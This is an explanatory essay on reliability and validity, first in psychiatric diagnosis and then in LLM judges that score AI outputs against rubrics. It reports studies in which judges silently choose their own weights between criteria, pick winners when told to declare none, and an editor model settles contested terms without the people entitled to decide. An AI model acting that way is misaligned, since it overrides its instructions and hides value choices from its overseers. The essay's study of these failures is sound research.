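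$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Now take something else we would like the score to predict, such as how patients are doing five years later, and call it $Y$. The random error has nothing to do with $Y$, so any correlation must come through the true score:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y) = \sqrt{\rho} \times \mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$$

Since no correlation can exceed 1, $X$ can't correlate with anything more strongly than $\sqrt{\rho}$. Lane, in *Measurement*, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.81, which can correlate at most 0.90 with another measure. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, treats kappa as a reliability coefficient, so the limit also applies to diagnoses. A kappa of 0.48, about the level of agreement in the recent survey of written cases, limits the correlation to about 0.69.

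We can check this against the two imaginary psychiatrists with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, whose kappa was 0.64 when half the patients had the disorder. Each psychiatrist's diagnosis then has a correlation of 0.80 with the truth, which is the square root of 0.64 and therefore the highest correlation possible with that kappa.

So Spitzer and Fleiss were right that low reliability limits validity, but they overstated how much. A diagnosis on which psychiatrists agree only at chance level is worthless, but one with a kappa of 0.28, the figure for major depression in the DSM-5 trials, could still have a correlation with the truth as high as 0.53. Kraemer also proposes a way to raise reliability without changing the definition, which is to combine several unreliable diagnoses. If three psychiatrists with a kappa of 0.48 assess a patient independently, the reliability of their average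 opinion is about 0.73, and the highest possible correlation with the truth rises from 0.69 to 0.86.

The formula gives no minimum, however. Suppose a hospital sorted its patients by month of birth. Two clerks reading the birth certificates would agree perfectly, so $\rho$ would be 1. But $\mathrm{corr}(T,Y)$ would be close to zero for nearly anything a doctor wants to know, and multiplying it by 1 would not increase it.

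The phrase "true score" can mislead, because $T$ is the average result the same procedure would give if many psychiatrists used it, not the truth about the patient. If a medical school taught all its students that hearing an accusing voice always means schizophrenia, their shared mistake would be part of $T$ and would make their diagnoses more reliable.

### Trading validity for agreement

The formula gives two ways to raise reliability. Better interviewing or more opinions reduce the random error without changing $T$, which can only help. Changing the definition changes $T$ as well, and the new $T$ may be less closely related to the illness.

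Suppose a committee wants one sign that predicts which patients will still be ill in five years. Flat emotion is hard to judge, with a reliability of 0.40, but it would correlate 0.70 with the outcome if judged without error. Living alone is easy to establish, with a reliability of 0.95, but its error-free correlation is 0.30. The observed correlation is the error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which gives 0.44 for flat emotion and 0.29 for living alone. A committee that looked only at agreement would choose living alone, even though its observed correlation with the outcome is a third lower. Flat emotion would be the better predictor unless its reliability fell below about 0.17.

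These numbers are invented, but the St. Louis group faced this kind of choice when it left flat affect and lack of guilt out of its criteria. The group isn't known to have measured what it lost by omitting them.

Nesse and Stein (2012), in *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology*, describe how psychiatrists long tried to separate depression that follows a misfortune from depression that arises from within. Psychiatrists have mostly given up, partly because they found it hard to do reliably. But the two kinds also have similar symptoms and respond similarly to treatment, so they may have been right to drop the distinction.

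The other example is grief. DSM-IV generally ruled out major depression in the two months after the death of a loved one. DSM-5 later removed that exception, which spares psychiatrists a difficult judgment. Nesse and Stein expected the removal to make diagnoses more consistent but less valid, and to defy common sense, since bereavement is not a mental disorder. Its supporters replied that depression after a death looks like any other depression, and that it made little sense to exempt bereavement but not divorce or financial ruin. If they are right, the change did not make diagnoses less valid. Greater agreement among psychiatrists under the new rule would not show which side is right.

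In mental testing, more reliability can reduce validity even when nobody drops a good question. *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* traces this discovery to Gulliksen in 1945. Reliability here means consistency between questions, not between judges. In the extreme case, ten questions that always get the same answer from the same person are perfectly consistent, but they reveal no more than one question would. A depression scale that asked about sadness in ten ways would have the same weakness.

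### What students stopped learning

Andreasen, whom Psychiatric Times (2025) describes as one of the leaders of DSM-III, thinks psychiatry "sacrificed" validity for reliability. She mainly objects to how people used the manual. The task force thought of the criteria as "gatekeepers", the minimum needed to make a diagnosis, and the manual's introduction told clinicians they would need to know more about a patient than the criteria covered. But medical schools adopted the manual as their main text on mental illness, and examiners tested students on the criteria. According to Andreasen, students then stopped learning about signs that weren't listed, and many clinicians reduced the patient's history to a checklist.

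Diagnostic criteria can select the right patients and still leave out important features of their illness. Suppose DSM-IV's criteria for schizophrenia selected exactly the right patients. A student who knew only those criteria would diagnose them correctly, but would not learn that trouble with memory and with controlling one's thoughts causes much of their lasting disability, because the criteria omitted such cognitive symptoms.

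Andreasen's article contains no measurements of what students knew before and after 1980, so its claim of a "death" is hard to assess. Older psychiatrists often think that younger ones know less. By her own account, psychoanalysts had also discouraged close attention to symptoms in the decades before DSM-III, so the average American student in 1965 may not have had much of this knowledge to lose. But the lists could keep it from coming back, since a researcher is unlikely to propose a better criterion for a sign they were never taught to see.

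### When a working definition becomes a fact

Hyman saw a related problem as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001. Grant review panels almost always required researchers to use the DSM categories, and so did most journals, even though most researchers knew the categories were provisional. Hyman calls the result an unintended "epistemic prison". Psychiatrists were *reifying* the categories, treating working definitions as real, separate diseases.

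This undermined the second half of the DSM-III plan. Research was supposed to correct the categories, but to get funding it had to assume them. Hyman was baffled to find that many genetic studies had collected only enough information about each person to make a DSM diagnosis. When the results were negative, the researchers couldn't regroup the same people by some other feature and look again. (The genetic methods of the time were also too weak, so better records might not have saved these studies.)

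In a Scottish family, researchers first linked a rearranged piece of chromosome 1 to schizophrenia, but they also found it in relatives with schizoaffective disorder and with recurrent major depression. A study that counted only the relatives with schizophrenia would have treated the others as unaffected.

Hyman's most practical example was the cognitive symptoms of schizophrenia. In the late 1990s, drug companies had made little effort to treat them, despite promising scientific leads. The Food and Drug Administration held that it could not, on its own, accept a target for new drugs that the DSM-IV criteria didn't mention. The agency, Hyman's institute, academics and the companies needed a series of special meetings to find a way around this. The list psychiatrists had agreed on had helped determine which symptoms companies tried to treat.

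Hyman also describes a 1999 study in which Andrews and colleagues applied the DSM-IV and ICD-10 criteria to the same group of people. The two manuals are often meant to define the same disorders, but their diagnoses matched for 83 percent of depressive episodes, 64 percent of cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 35 percent of cases of post-traumatic stress disorder, so the two definitions of post-traumatic stress disorder can't both mark the boundary of a single disease.

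### Useful without a natural boundary

Hyman could make these criticisms only because psychiatrists had explicit definitions to compare. Nesse and Stein argue that DSM-III revealed many of psychiatry's problems rather than causing them. Before 1980, nobody could have measured how many patients fit several diagnoses at once, because the diagnoses had no exact criteria. Hyman partly disagrees, since he thinks the manual split some disorders too finely and so created some of the overlap. Lilienfeld, Smith and Watts (2016), in *Diagnosis and Classification*, mention a patient who met the criteria for all ten personality disorders, and it is hard to believe that the patient had ten separate illnesses.

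Shared definitions also helped patients. Hyman reports that the gap in schizophrenia rates between the United States and Britain disappeared after DSM-III restricted the diagnosis to illness lasting at least six months. Some Americans who had been diagnosed with schizophrenia turned out to fit bipolar disorder, which lithium treats. The six-month rule had no empirical basis, but it may have helped some of these patients get the right drug.

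Kendell and Jablensky distinguish validity from utility, which explains how an arbitrary line can be worth drawing. To them, a diagnosis defined by symptoms is valid only if a *zone of rarity* separates it from its neighbors, meaning that few patients fall in between. A diagnosis defined by something more basic, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, is valid only if that feature clearly distinguishes it from similar conditions. By this standard, a diagnosis is either valid or not, but its *utility* is a matter of degree. A diagnosis is useful if a doctor can learn something important from it about the patient's prospects or likely response to treatment, or if it gives researchers something to test. The diagnosis of high blood pressure is useful in this way, although nobody has found a natural gap between high and normal pressure.

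In 2003 Kendell and Jablensky thought that researchers had mostly not done the studies needed to look for zones of rarity. Most of the evidence since then suggests that such zones don't exist. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that mood disorders, anxiety disorders and most personality disorders appear to be matters of degree. The evidence for a separate category is strongest for schizophrenia and autism, but even those results conflict.

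Spitzer used the word "validity" for roughly what Kendell and Jablensky call utility, so some of the argument over whether DSM diagnoses are valid is about what the word means. How much it matters whether a diagnosis has a natural boundary depends on what the diagnosis is for. If Ruth's doctor wants to know whether she is likely to recover, a category that predicts recovery is enough, with or without a natural boundary. The lack of one matters more to a geneticist looking for causes.

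The definition of schizophrenia that best predicts outcome may not be the best one for studying heredity. According to Kendell and Jablensky, the DSM-IV definition predicts outcome well, largely because it requires six months of illness, and people who have been ill that long are more likely to stay ill. A much broader definition, which includes milder related conditions, is better for studying heredity. Rodríguez Puente argues that when different kinds of evidence favor different definitions, psychiatrists have to make a value judgment about which kind matters more, which they can't settle by collecting more data.

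### Two scales for one symptom

Some researchers want to give up the DSM categories and study symptoms directly. Montero-Espinoza (2025), in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, argues that symptoms have a similar problem, using the example of *anhedonia*, the inability to enjoy normally pleasant things.

Two of the standard questionnaires for anhedonia measure different things. Chapman and colleagues designed theirs in 1976 to detect a lifelong inability to feel pleasure, which they associated with schizophrenia, and tried to exclude the temporary kind found in depression. It includes the statement "I have always had a number of favorite foods." The Snaith-Hamilton scale measures the current ability to feel pleasure, with statements such as "I would be able to enjoy my favorite meal." Ruth, who loved food until a month ago, could truthfully agree with the first statement and disagree with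 the second. If her other answers followed the same pattern, she would have anhedonia on the Snaith-Hamilton scale but not on Chapman's.

Scales for whole disorders differ too. Montero-Espinoza cites a 2017 analysis by Fried of seven common depression scales, which together covered 52 symptoms. About 40 percent of the symptoms appeared on only one scale, and 12 percent on all seven.

Montero-Espinoza thinks researchers can use different scales, because a rough population survey and a drug trial need different things from a scale. The problem arises when researchers use one scale without saying why and then draw conclusions about anhedonia or depression in general. The anhedonia example shows only that the two scales can give different results for the same person. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to give both to the same patients. But the depression scales overlap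 so little that a drug could succeed on one and fail on another, even if every rater scored both perfectly.

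## When judges of AI outputs disagree: unclear rubric or mistaken judge

Scoring AI outputs raises many of the same problems as scoring symptoms. Much of what AI systems write, such as medical advice or a research report, has no single correct version, so people score it with a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), for example, contains 2,593 expert-written criteria for AI-written research reports. A person can apply the criteria, but developers often use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that reads the output and the rubric and returns a score. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that these scores serve as both test results and training rewards, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the next system behaves.

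### Five reasons for two scores

Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether it should switch to electric buses. Two LLM judges, Alder and Birch, score the report from 1 to 5 for being "thorough but concise". Alder gives it a 4 and Birch a 2. Each of the five sources of variance has a rough equivalent here:

| Source | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | The system wrote a new report for Birch, and this one leaves out maintenance costs | Give both judges the same saved report |
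| Occasion variance | Birch would have given a 4 on another run | Run each judge several times |
| Information variance | Birch's copy stops before the appendix on charging | Compare what each judge received |
| Observation variance | Birch has the appendix but overlooks it | Ask each judge to quote the passages behind its score |
| Criterion variance | Both judges find the same strengths and faults, and the rubric allows either score | Score thoroughness and concision separately, then combine them by one fixed rule |

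Occasion variance is the loosest match, because a saved report doesn't change the way an illness does. Instead the judge varies, because language models usually generate text partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small models scored the same answers 50 times, and noise from the judges accounted for 44.7 percent of the variation in scores. Rerunning an LLM judge is easier than repeating an interview, since the model retains no memory of its first score. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one fixed prompt measures only this noise, not how much rewording the instructions would change the score.

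Information variance matters most for *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and leave a long record. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty records, the fault did not change the agent's final reply to the customer. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged many of these 200 records, but it flagged the faultless versions just as often. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of 100 faultless records. Rewording the rubric would not have given the first judge the steps it was missing.

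The more thorough judge also made mistakes. Mohammadi had added an invented promise to the reply in 50 records, and the judge caught only nine of the promises. The judge had the replies, and the agent's written procedure settled the rule by allowing only statements that the record supported, so the 41 misses were observer errors.

Of the possible explanations for Alder and Birch's scores, only criterion variance is a problem with the rubric. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several meanings, from vague ones, which have a clear meaning but fuzzy boundaries. "Thorough" is ambiguous because it could mean covering every topic or going deeply into the main ones. "Concise" is mostly vague. The council could fix "thorough" by listing the required topics and "concise" by setting a word limit.

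"Thorough but concise" would still give no way to trade one quality against the other. Suppose the system writes a long report and a short one, and both judges give the long one 5 for thoroughness and 2 for concision, and the short one 4 for each. If thoroughness has weight $w$ and concision has the rest, the long report scores

$$5w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 3w$$

and the short one scores 4 whatever the weight. The long report wins if $w$ is above two thirds. If Alder uses a weight of 0.75, the long report wins by 4.25 to 4. If Birch weighs the two equally, it loses by 3.5 to 4. They agree about everything in both reports, and neither has broken a rule.

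### One omission, three score bands

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLM judges score 15 Thai bar-exam essays. As in the US-UK videotape experiment, every judge worked from the same material: the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

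The rules give each answer a score range based on whether its conclusion is correct and how good its reasoning is. An answer with a correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 points out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". The rules don't define these words.

Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1 of the Thai Civil and Commercial Code, an exception that protects people who act in good faith. The model answer treated that section as decisive. The table gives the scores of the examiners and of the three LLM judges that the researchers studied most closely:

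| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5.50 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.08 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.21 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

The six judges placed the first answer in three different bands, though they all seem to have noticed the same missing section. The three LLM judges named it in every explanation, and the examiners pointed to it in their comments. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, the LLM judges rated the reasoning acceptable, and the other two examiners called it good.

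Examiner A's average was more than five points below those of B and C on these three answers, but less than a point below on the other 12, so harsh marking alone does not explain the gap. Without the three answers, agreement among the examiners rises from 0.36 to 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, close to the 0.79 of the three LLM judges. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the rubric, not the judges, caused the disagreement.

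I would put it slightly more weakly.

The first candidate argued from good faith without citing the section number. Examiner A may have missed that argument, which would be an observer error. The same low score on three answers looks more like a firm rule than a lapse, but all three answered the same question, and only one examiner took the strict view. The researchers deliberately kept the examiners from discussing sample answers beforehand. A short meeting might have settled the point without changing the rules.

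The written rules did help the three LLM judges agree. Agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the rules, and further, to 0.47, when they withheld the model answer.

### Criteria without weights

Clear criteria may not determine which response is better if nobody has decided how much each one counts. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One response offers two options and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. The rubric has a criterion for each of these four features, so each response meets two. If the criteria met by the first response have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

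Pan and colleagues tested what LLM judges do when each of two answers is better on a different criterion. They used simple tasks, such as unit conversions, so that a program could verify which criteria each answer met. They showed GPT-6.1-sol 200 such pairs, each in both orders. When the instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on one, the model never picked a winner in 400 trials. When the instructions didn't cover trade-offs, it picked one in 176 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state how it had weighed the criteria, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion".

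Both conditions used the same judge and answers, so the difference came from the instructions, although the required output format also changed. The experiment used only one judge, so it doesn't measure disagreement between judges. Two judges will disagree if they silently choose different weights, but if they choose the same ones, they will agree on a verdict that the rubric doesn't support.

Picking a winner when criteria conflict can also be an observer error. Pan and colleagues gave six smaller models the exact results for each criterion, told them to declare conflicts undecided, and banned majority voting. The models handled every clear case correctly but picked winners in 9 to 81 percent of the conflicts. In a related test, models that could reason before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 conflicts. A better judge can avoid this kind of error, but it can't tell how to weigh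 the criteria if nobody has decided that.

### Different judges, same rubric

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six LLM judges six yes-or-no questions about the same chatbot responses. For English responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms, agreement among the judges (alpha) was 0.90 on whether the chatbot had refused and 0.60 on whether the response was safe. For requests such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, agreement on safety was −0.04.

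Much of that last result comes from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges mostly rated them safe. One outlying judge can have a large effect on alpha. If five judges rated every response safe and a sixth rated every one unsafe, two thirds of the pairs of verdicts would match, but alpha would be −0.2.

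Haiku may also have followed the rubric most closely. In the judges' instructions, unsafe "can mean" several things, including "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". If the rubric makes all such advice unsafe, the other five judges made observer errors. If "can" leaves the decision to the judge, the disagreement is criterion variance.

The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one version of the rubric and had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. The researchers could also have asked each judge whether the response gave advice in a regulated field. If all six had said yes and still disagreed about safety, they would have been using different rules.

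Some of the inconsistency arose within a single judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash called a predicted credit score safe in English but the Hindi translation unsafe, partly because it lacked a disclaimer. Differences between judges' rules can't explain that, though a vague definition makes it easier for one judge to be inconsistent. In the Thai study, GPT-5.4 Mini made a clearer mistake. It repeatedly wrote that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete and then put the answer in the band for good reasoning.

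Another of Pan and colleagues' experiments comes closer to separating the causes. They took 23 pairs of chatbot responses for which four people agreed that each response was better than the other on at least one of three criteria (helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness). They told four LLM judges to declare no winner in such cases. GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials, and the other three did so in more than half of theirs. But every winner followed from the judge's own scores on the three criteria, so the judges had combined the scores as instructed and disagreed with the people about the scores. The judges may have misread the responses or had a different idea of what "helpful" means.

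Judges also differ in how strict they are. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 LLM judges scored the same Portuguese essays three times each. The judges were fairly consistent from run to run, but the strictest and the most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. On English essays, the gap was 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1 percent. People could evidently apply a common standard to these essays, but the human raters' training may have supplied rules missing from the condensed version of the official scoring materials that the LLM judges were given.

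When human experts disagree, it is no easier to tell whether the rubric or a judge is at fault. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of them. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to individual cases. The rubric could still be at fault, because a vague criterion may cause disagreement only in borderline cases.

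The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question put to the chatbot was ambiguous or lacked context, but real medical uncertainty made no difference.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

The comparison with psychiatry is weakest when judges agree. Psychiatrists from one hospital may share a mistaken habit, but the US-UK project could expose such habits by bringing in psychiatrists trained in another country. An outsider is harder to find among LLM judges, because models from different companies may have learned from much the same text by similar methods.

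Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often LLM judges make the same errors when choosing the better of two responses. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.206 are equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company. The earlier calculation, which found that three psychiatrists' combined opinion is much more reliable than one psychiatrist's, assumed independent errors, so it would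 be too optimistic here.

An LLM judge can also make the same mistake as the system it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Similarly, a psychiatrist who shared a patient's delusion would not record it as a symptom.

But shared errors don't always come from shared training. Rao and Callison-Burch compared several kinds of AI judge on seven sets of outputs with graded criteria, and on all seven the judges agreed with each other more than with the human raters. On one set, essays by learners of English, the human raters gave 36 percent of their ratings at the top two levels, while none of the five judges in the main comparison gave more than about 4 percent. The top level for grammar was labeled "native-like", and a judge who took that literally would rarely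 give it to a learner. The human raters may have had an unwritten understanding that the label meant something less demanding.

If so, a gap in the rubric led all the judges to make the same error. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't distinguish this from the effects of shared training or a general reluctance to give top marks. They suggest giving the same rubric to people without rater training. If those people also scored the essays too low, the rubric's wording would be the more likely cause.

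Agreement among LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric is clear. In the Thai study, 22 of the 26 LLM judges gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and none consistently scored them as low as Examiner A did. Their averages ranged from about 5 to 8.5, so they mainly agreed that the answers were not close to worthless. A bar council that tested its rules only on LLM judges could easily have missed that a qualified examiner read them completely differently. Making judges agree more doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that rewriting the most disputed parts of a rubric brought LLM judges closer to each other but not to human raters.

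## What rewriting a rubric can and cannot fix

When LLM judges disagree over a word in a rubric, the obvious response is to rewrite that part of the rubric. The disagreement shows which wording to change, so nobody has to collect human ratings first. Han and Kim tested this approach in the October 2026 experiment mentioned above.

### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the rubrics into sub-criteria, except where the official criteria were already separate, for a total of 75. Five LLM judges marked a fifth of the material, giving a pass or fail and a short reason for each sub-criterion. Han and Kim counted how often each pair of judges disagreed. The editor then read the items the judges had disagreed on and rewrote the most disputed sub-criteria once each. For any one quality, it rewrote at most five sub-criteria and never more than half of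 them. Where possible, it added an example that every judge had passed and one that every judge had failed.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored the rest of the material under six versions of each rubric:

- the original instructions to human annotators
- a published judging prompt for the same kind of task
- a single rewrite of the whole rubric, made without looking at the disagreements
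- the original rubric as a list of sub-criteria
- that list with the most disputed sub-criteria rewritten
- that list with an equal number of randomly chosen other sub-criteria rewritten

The version with random rewrites is the important control, because any edit that adds examples might raise agreement. The random rewrites contained more examples than the targeted ones.

The material came from three datasets with existing human ratings. SummEval has news summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. HealthBench has medical conversations with a chatbot, and physicians judged whether its reply met a criterion. USR Topical-Chat has dialogue replies rated on six qualities.

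Han and Kim fixed four hypotheses in advance. Three of them concerned the differences in this table:

| Effect of rewriting the disputed sub-criteria | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Agreement among judges, compared with random rewrites | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Agreement with humans, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |

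Han and Kim measured the judges' agreement with each other using Krippendorff's alpha. They counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95 percent interval excluded zero. Only the two SummEval results qualified. On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, which removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The random rewrites produced almost none of this gain, so the judges' disagreements did show which clauses they were reading differently.

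Agreement with humans didn't change detectably on any dataset, perhaps partly for statistical reasons. For SummEval, Han and Kim compared the experts with the average of the five judges' scores, and averaging already removes most of the judges' random disagreement. If the new wording had only removed random error, agreement with the experts would have risen by roughly 0.008, by the formula for how reliability limits a correlation. That gain is too small for the experiment to detect. But the interval for the change, from −0.037 to +0.021, is evidence against a large gain, which we might expect if the new wording had led the judges to read the rubric as the experts did.

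On all three datasets, the judges agreed with humans slightly less after the targeted rewrites of disputed clauses than after the random rewrites. All three intervals for the difference include zero, so this could easily be chance.

The null results on the other datasets are harder to interpret. On HealthBench the editor changed only five of 34 criteria, which affected 15 percent of the scored items, so even a large improvement on those items would hardly have changed the total.

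An exploratory test of the remaining hypothesis compared the three Claude judges with three small judges from different companies. The Claude judges agreed with each other more than the small judges did on every dataset, and rewriting the rubric narrowed that gap only on SummEval. Claude Haiku belongs to both groups, and the groups also differ in model size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a company.

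Judges could agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose Alder and Birch, who judged the report on electric buses, read "thorough" differently. An editor model defines it as covering every topic, and they stop disagreeing. If the council wanted depth, both judges are now using the wrong definition, because the editor had read their reasons but had no information about what the council meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

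### Why judges may match each other better than people

The September 2026 comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch shows how large that gap can be. Its judges agreed more with each other than with people. The table gives averages for four of the judges: three LLMs and Jev, a "decision model" that chooses among permitted answers without writing text. The measure of agreement is a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

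| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One human rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | Not available |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (USR Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
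| Dialogue replies (USR PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges could produce this pattern by sharing a private standard, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that noisy labels or a common offset could also produce it.

Noise in the human labels can by itself make judges agree with each other more than with the labels. Suppose the judges and the human raters measure the same quality, but the judges' scores have a reliability of 0.70 and the labels only 0.40. Two judges would then correlate at 0.70 with each other, but a judge would correlate with the labels at only $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.40}$, or 0.53. This explanation is plausible because, on four of the six sets that allow the comparison, the judges matched the human labels better than one human rater matched the others (last column of the table).

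A common offset means that all the judges are stricter or more lenient than the human raters by a similar amount. If every judge gives a 3 where the raters give a 4, the judges agree perfectly with each other but never with the raters. Adding one level to each judge's score would fix this without changing the rubric. On six of the seven sets, all four judges scored lower than the raters on average.

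An offset in strictness can't explain everything, however. When Jev was confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch expected 50 percent, based on how often each judge made that mistake on other outputs with the same criterion and label, an estimate that already accounts for strictness. But where several people had rated the output, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors involved items the raters had disagreed on, so many of those labels may be doubtful.

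### Who should settle a contested word

An editor model that defines "thorough" for a town council is making a decision that belongs to the council. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (March 2026) calls this "ambiguity collapse", which happens when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings and bypasses the people who would normally argue about which one to use.

One of its examples is a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The rubric relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics understand differently. A judge model has to pick a meaning before it can give a score, and anyone who sees only the score may take it for a measurement. Courts also interpret ambiguous terms, but they give their reasons under their own names, and the loser can appeal. A judge model may apply its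 interpretation to millions of outputs without any such procedure.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* suggests that more agreement could make matters worse. It discusses a study by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied the principles Anthropic had written to guide its models' behavior. The judges disagreed in 85 percent of scenarios about what counted as benefiting humanity. He and colleagues proposed refining such rules until the disagreement disappeared. The article argues that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, and that unanimous judges would only hide that disagreement.

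There are good reasons to settle the meaning anyway. An organization that has to decide whether to release a system can't wait until everyone agrees on what "harmful" means. If it compares two systems, it needs to hold both to the same standard. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a system trained to write research reports, argues that concrete rubric items leave less room for a judge's biases and make scores comparable from one run to the next. Critics can also inspect a written definition. They could read DSM-III's six-month rule for schizophrenia and object to it, which they couldn't have done if the rule had existed only in one psychiatrist's head.

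*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* concedes that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. Its argument is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often the choice does harm. The argument is strongest against definitions that nobody wrote down or that a model chose without telling anyone, and much weaker against a council that debates what it wants from a report and puts the answer in the rubric. The article also describes a practical compromise, which it credits to Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy if the verdicts differ.

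### Whether more specific rubrics help

Specific criteria written by people usually bring LLM judges closer to experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges told good answers from bad ones better with human-written criteria for each question than with coarser criteria or none. Criteria that models wrote without extra material tended to be generic. In *iRULER* (2026), the weighted kappa between an LLM scorer and two writing tutors was 0.88 when the scorer used a rubric and 0.76 when it didn't. In *PRBench* (2025), which has experts write the criteria for professional tasks, two of the LLM judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts.

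The kind of detail in a rubric matters, though. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested edits with two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Adding examples and context, and asking about each quality in a separate request, raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters on word choice in essays from about 0.45 to 0.55. For Llama, the full set of edits led to a lower correlation on word choice than separate requests alone.

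Breaking a judgment into smaller questions could also reduce agreement with people. When GPT-4o judged how well a response followed instructions, its single overall score had a correlation of 0.54 with people's judgments. The correlation fell to 0.17 when it answered a list of yes-or-no questions in one request, because it answered yes too often. Asking each question separately raised the correlation to 0.46, still below that of the overall score. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the share of yes answers is a poor summary because it treats every question as equally important.

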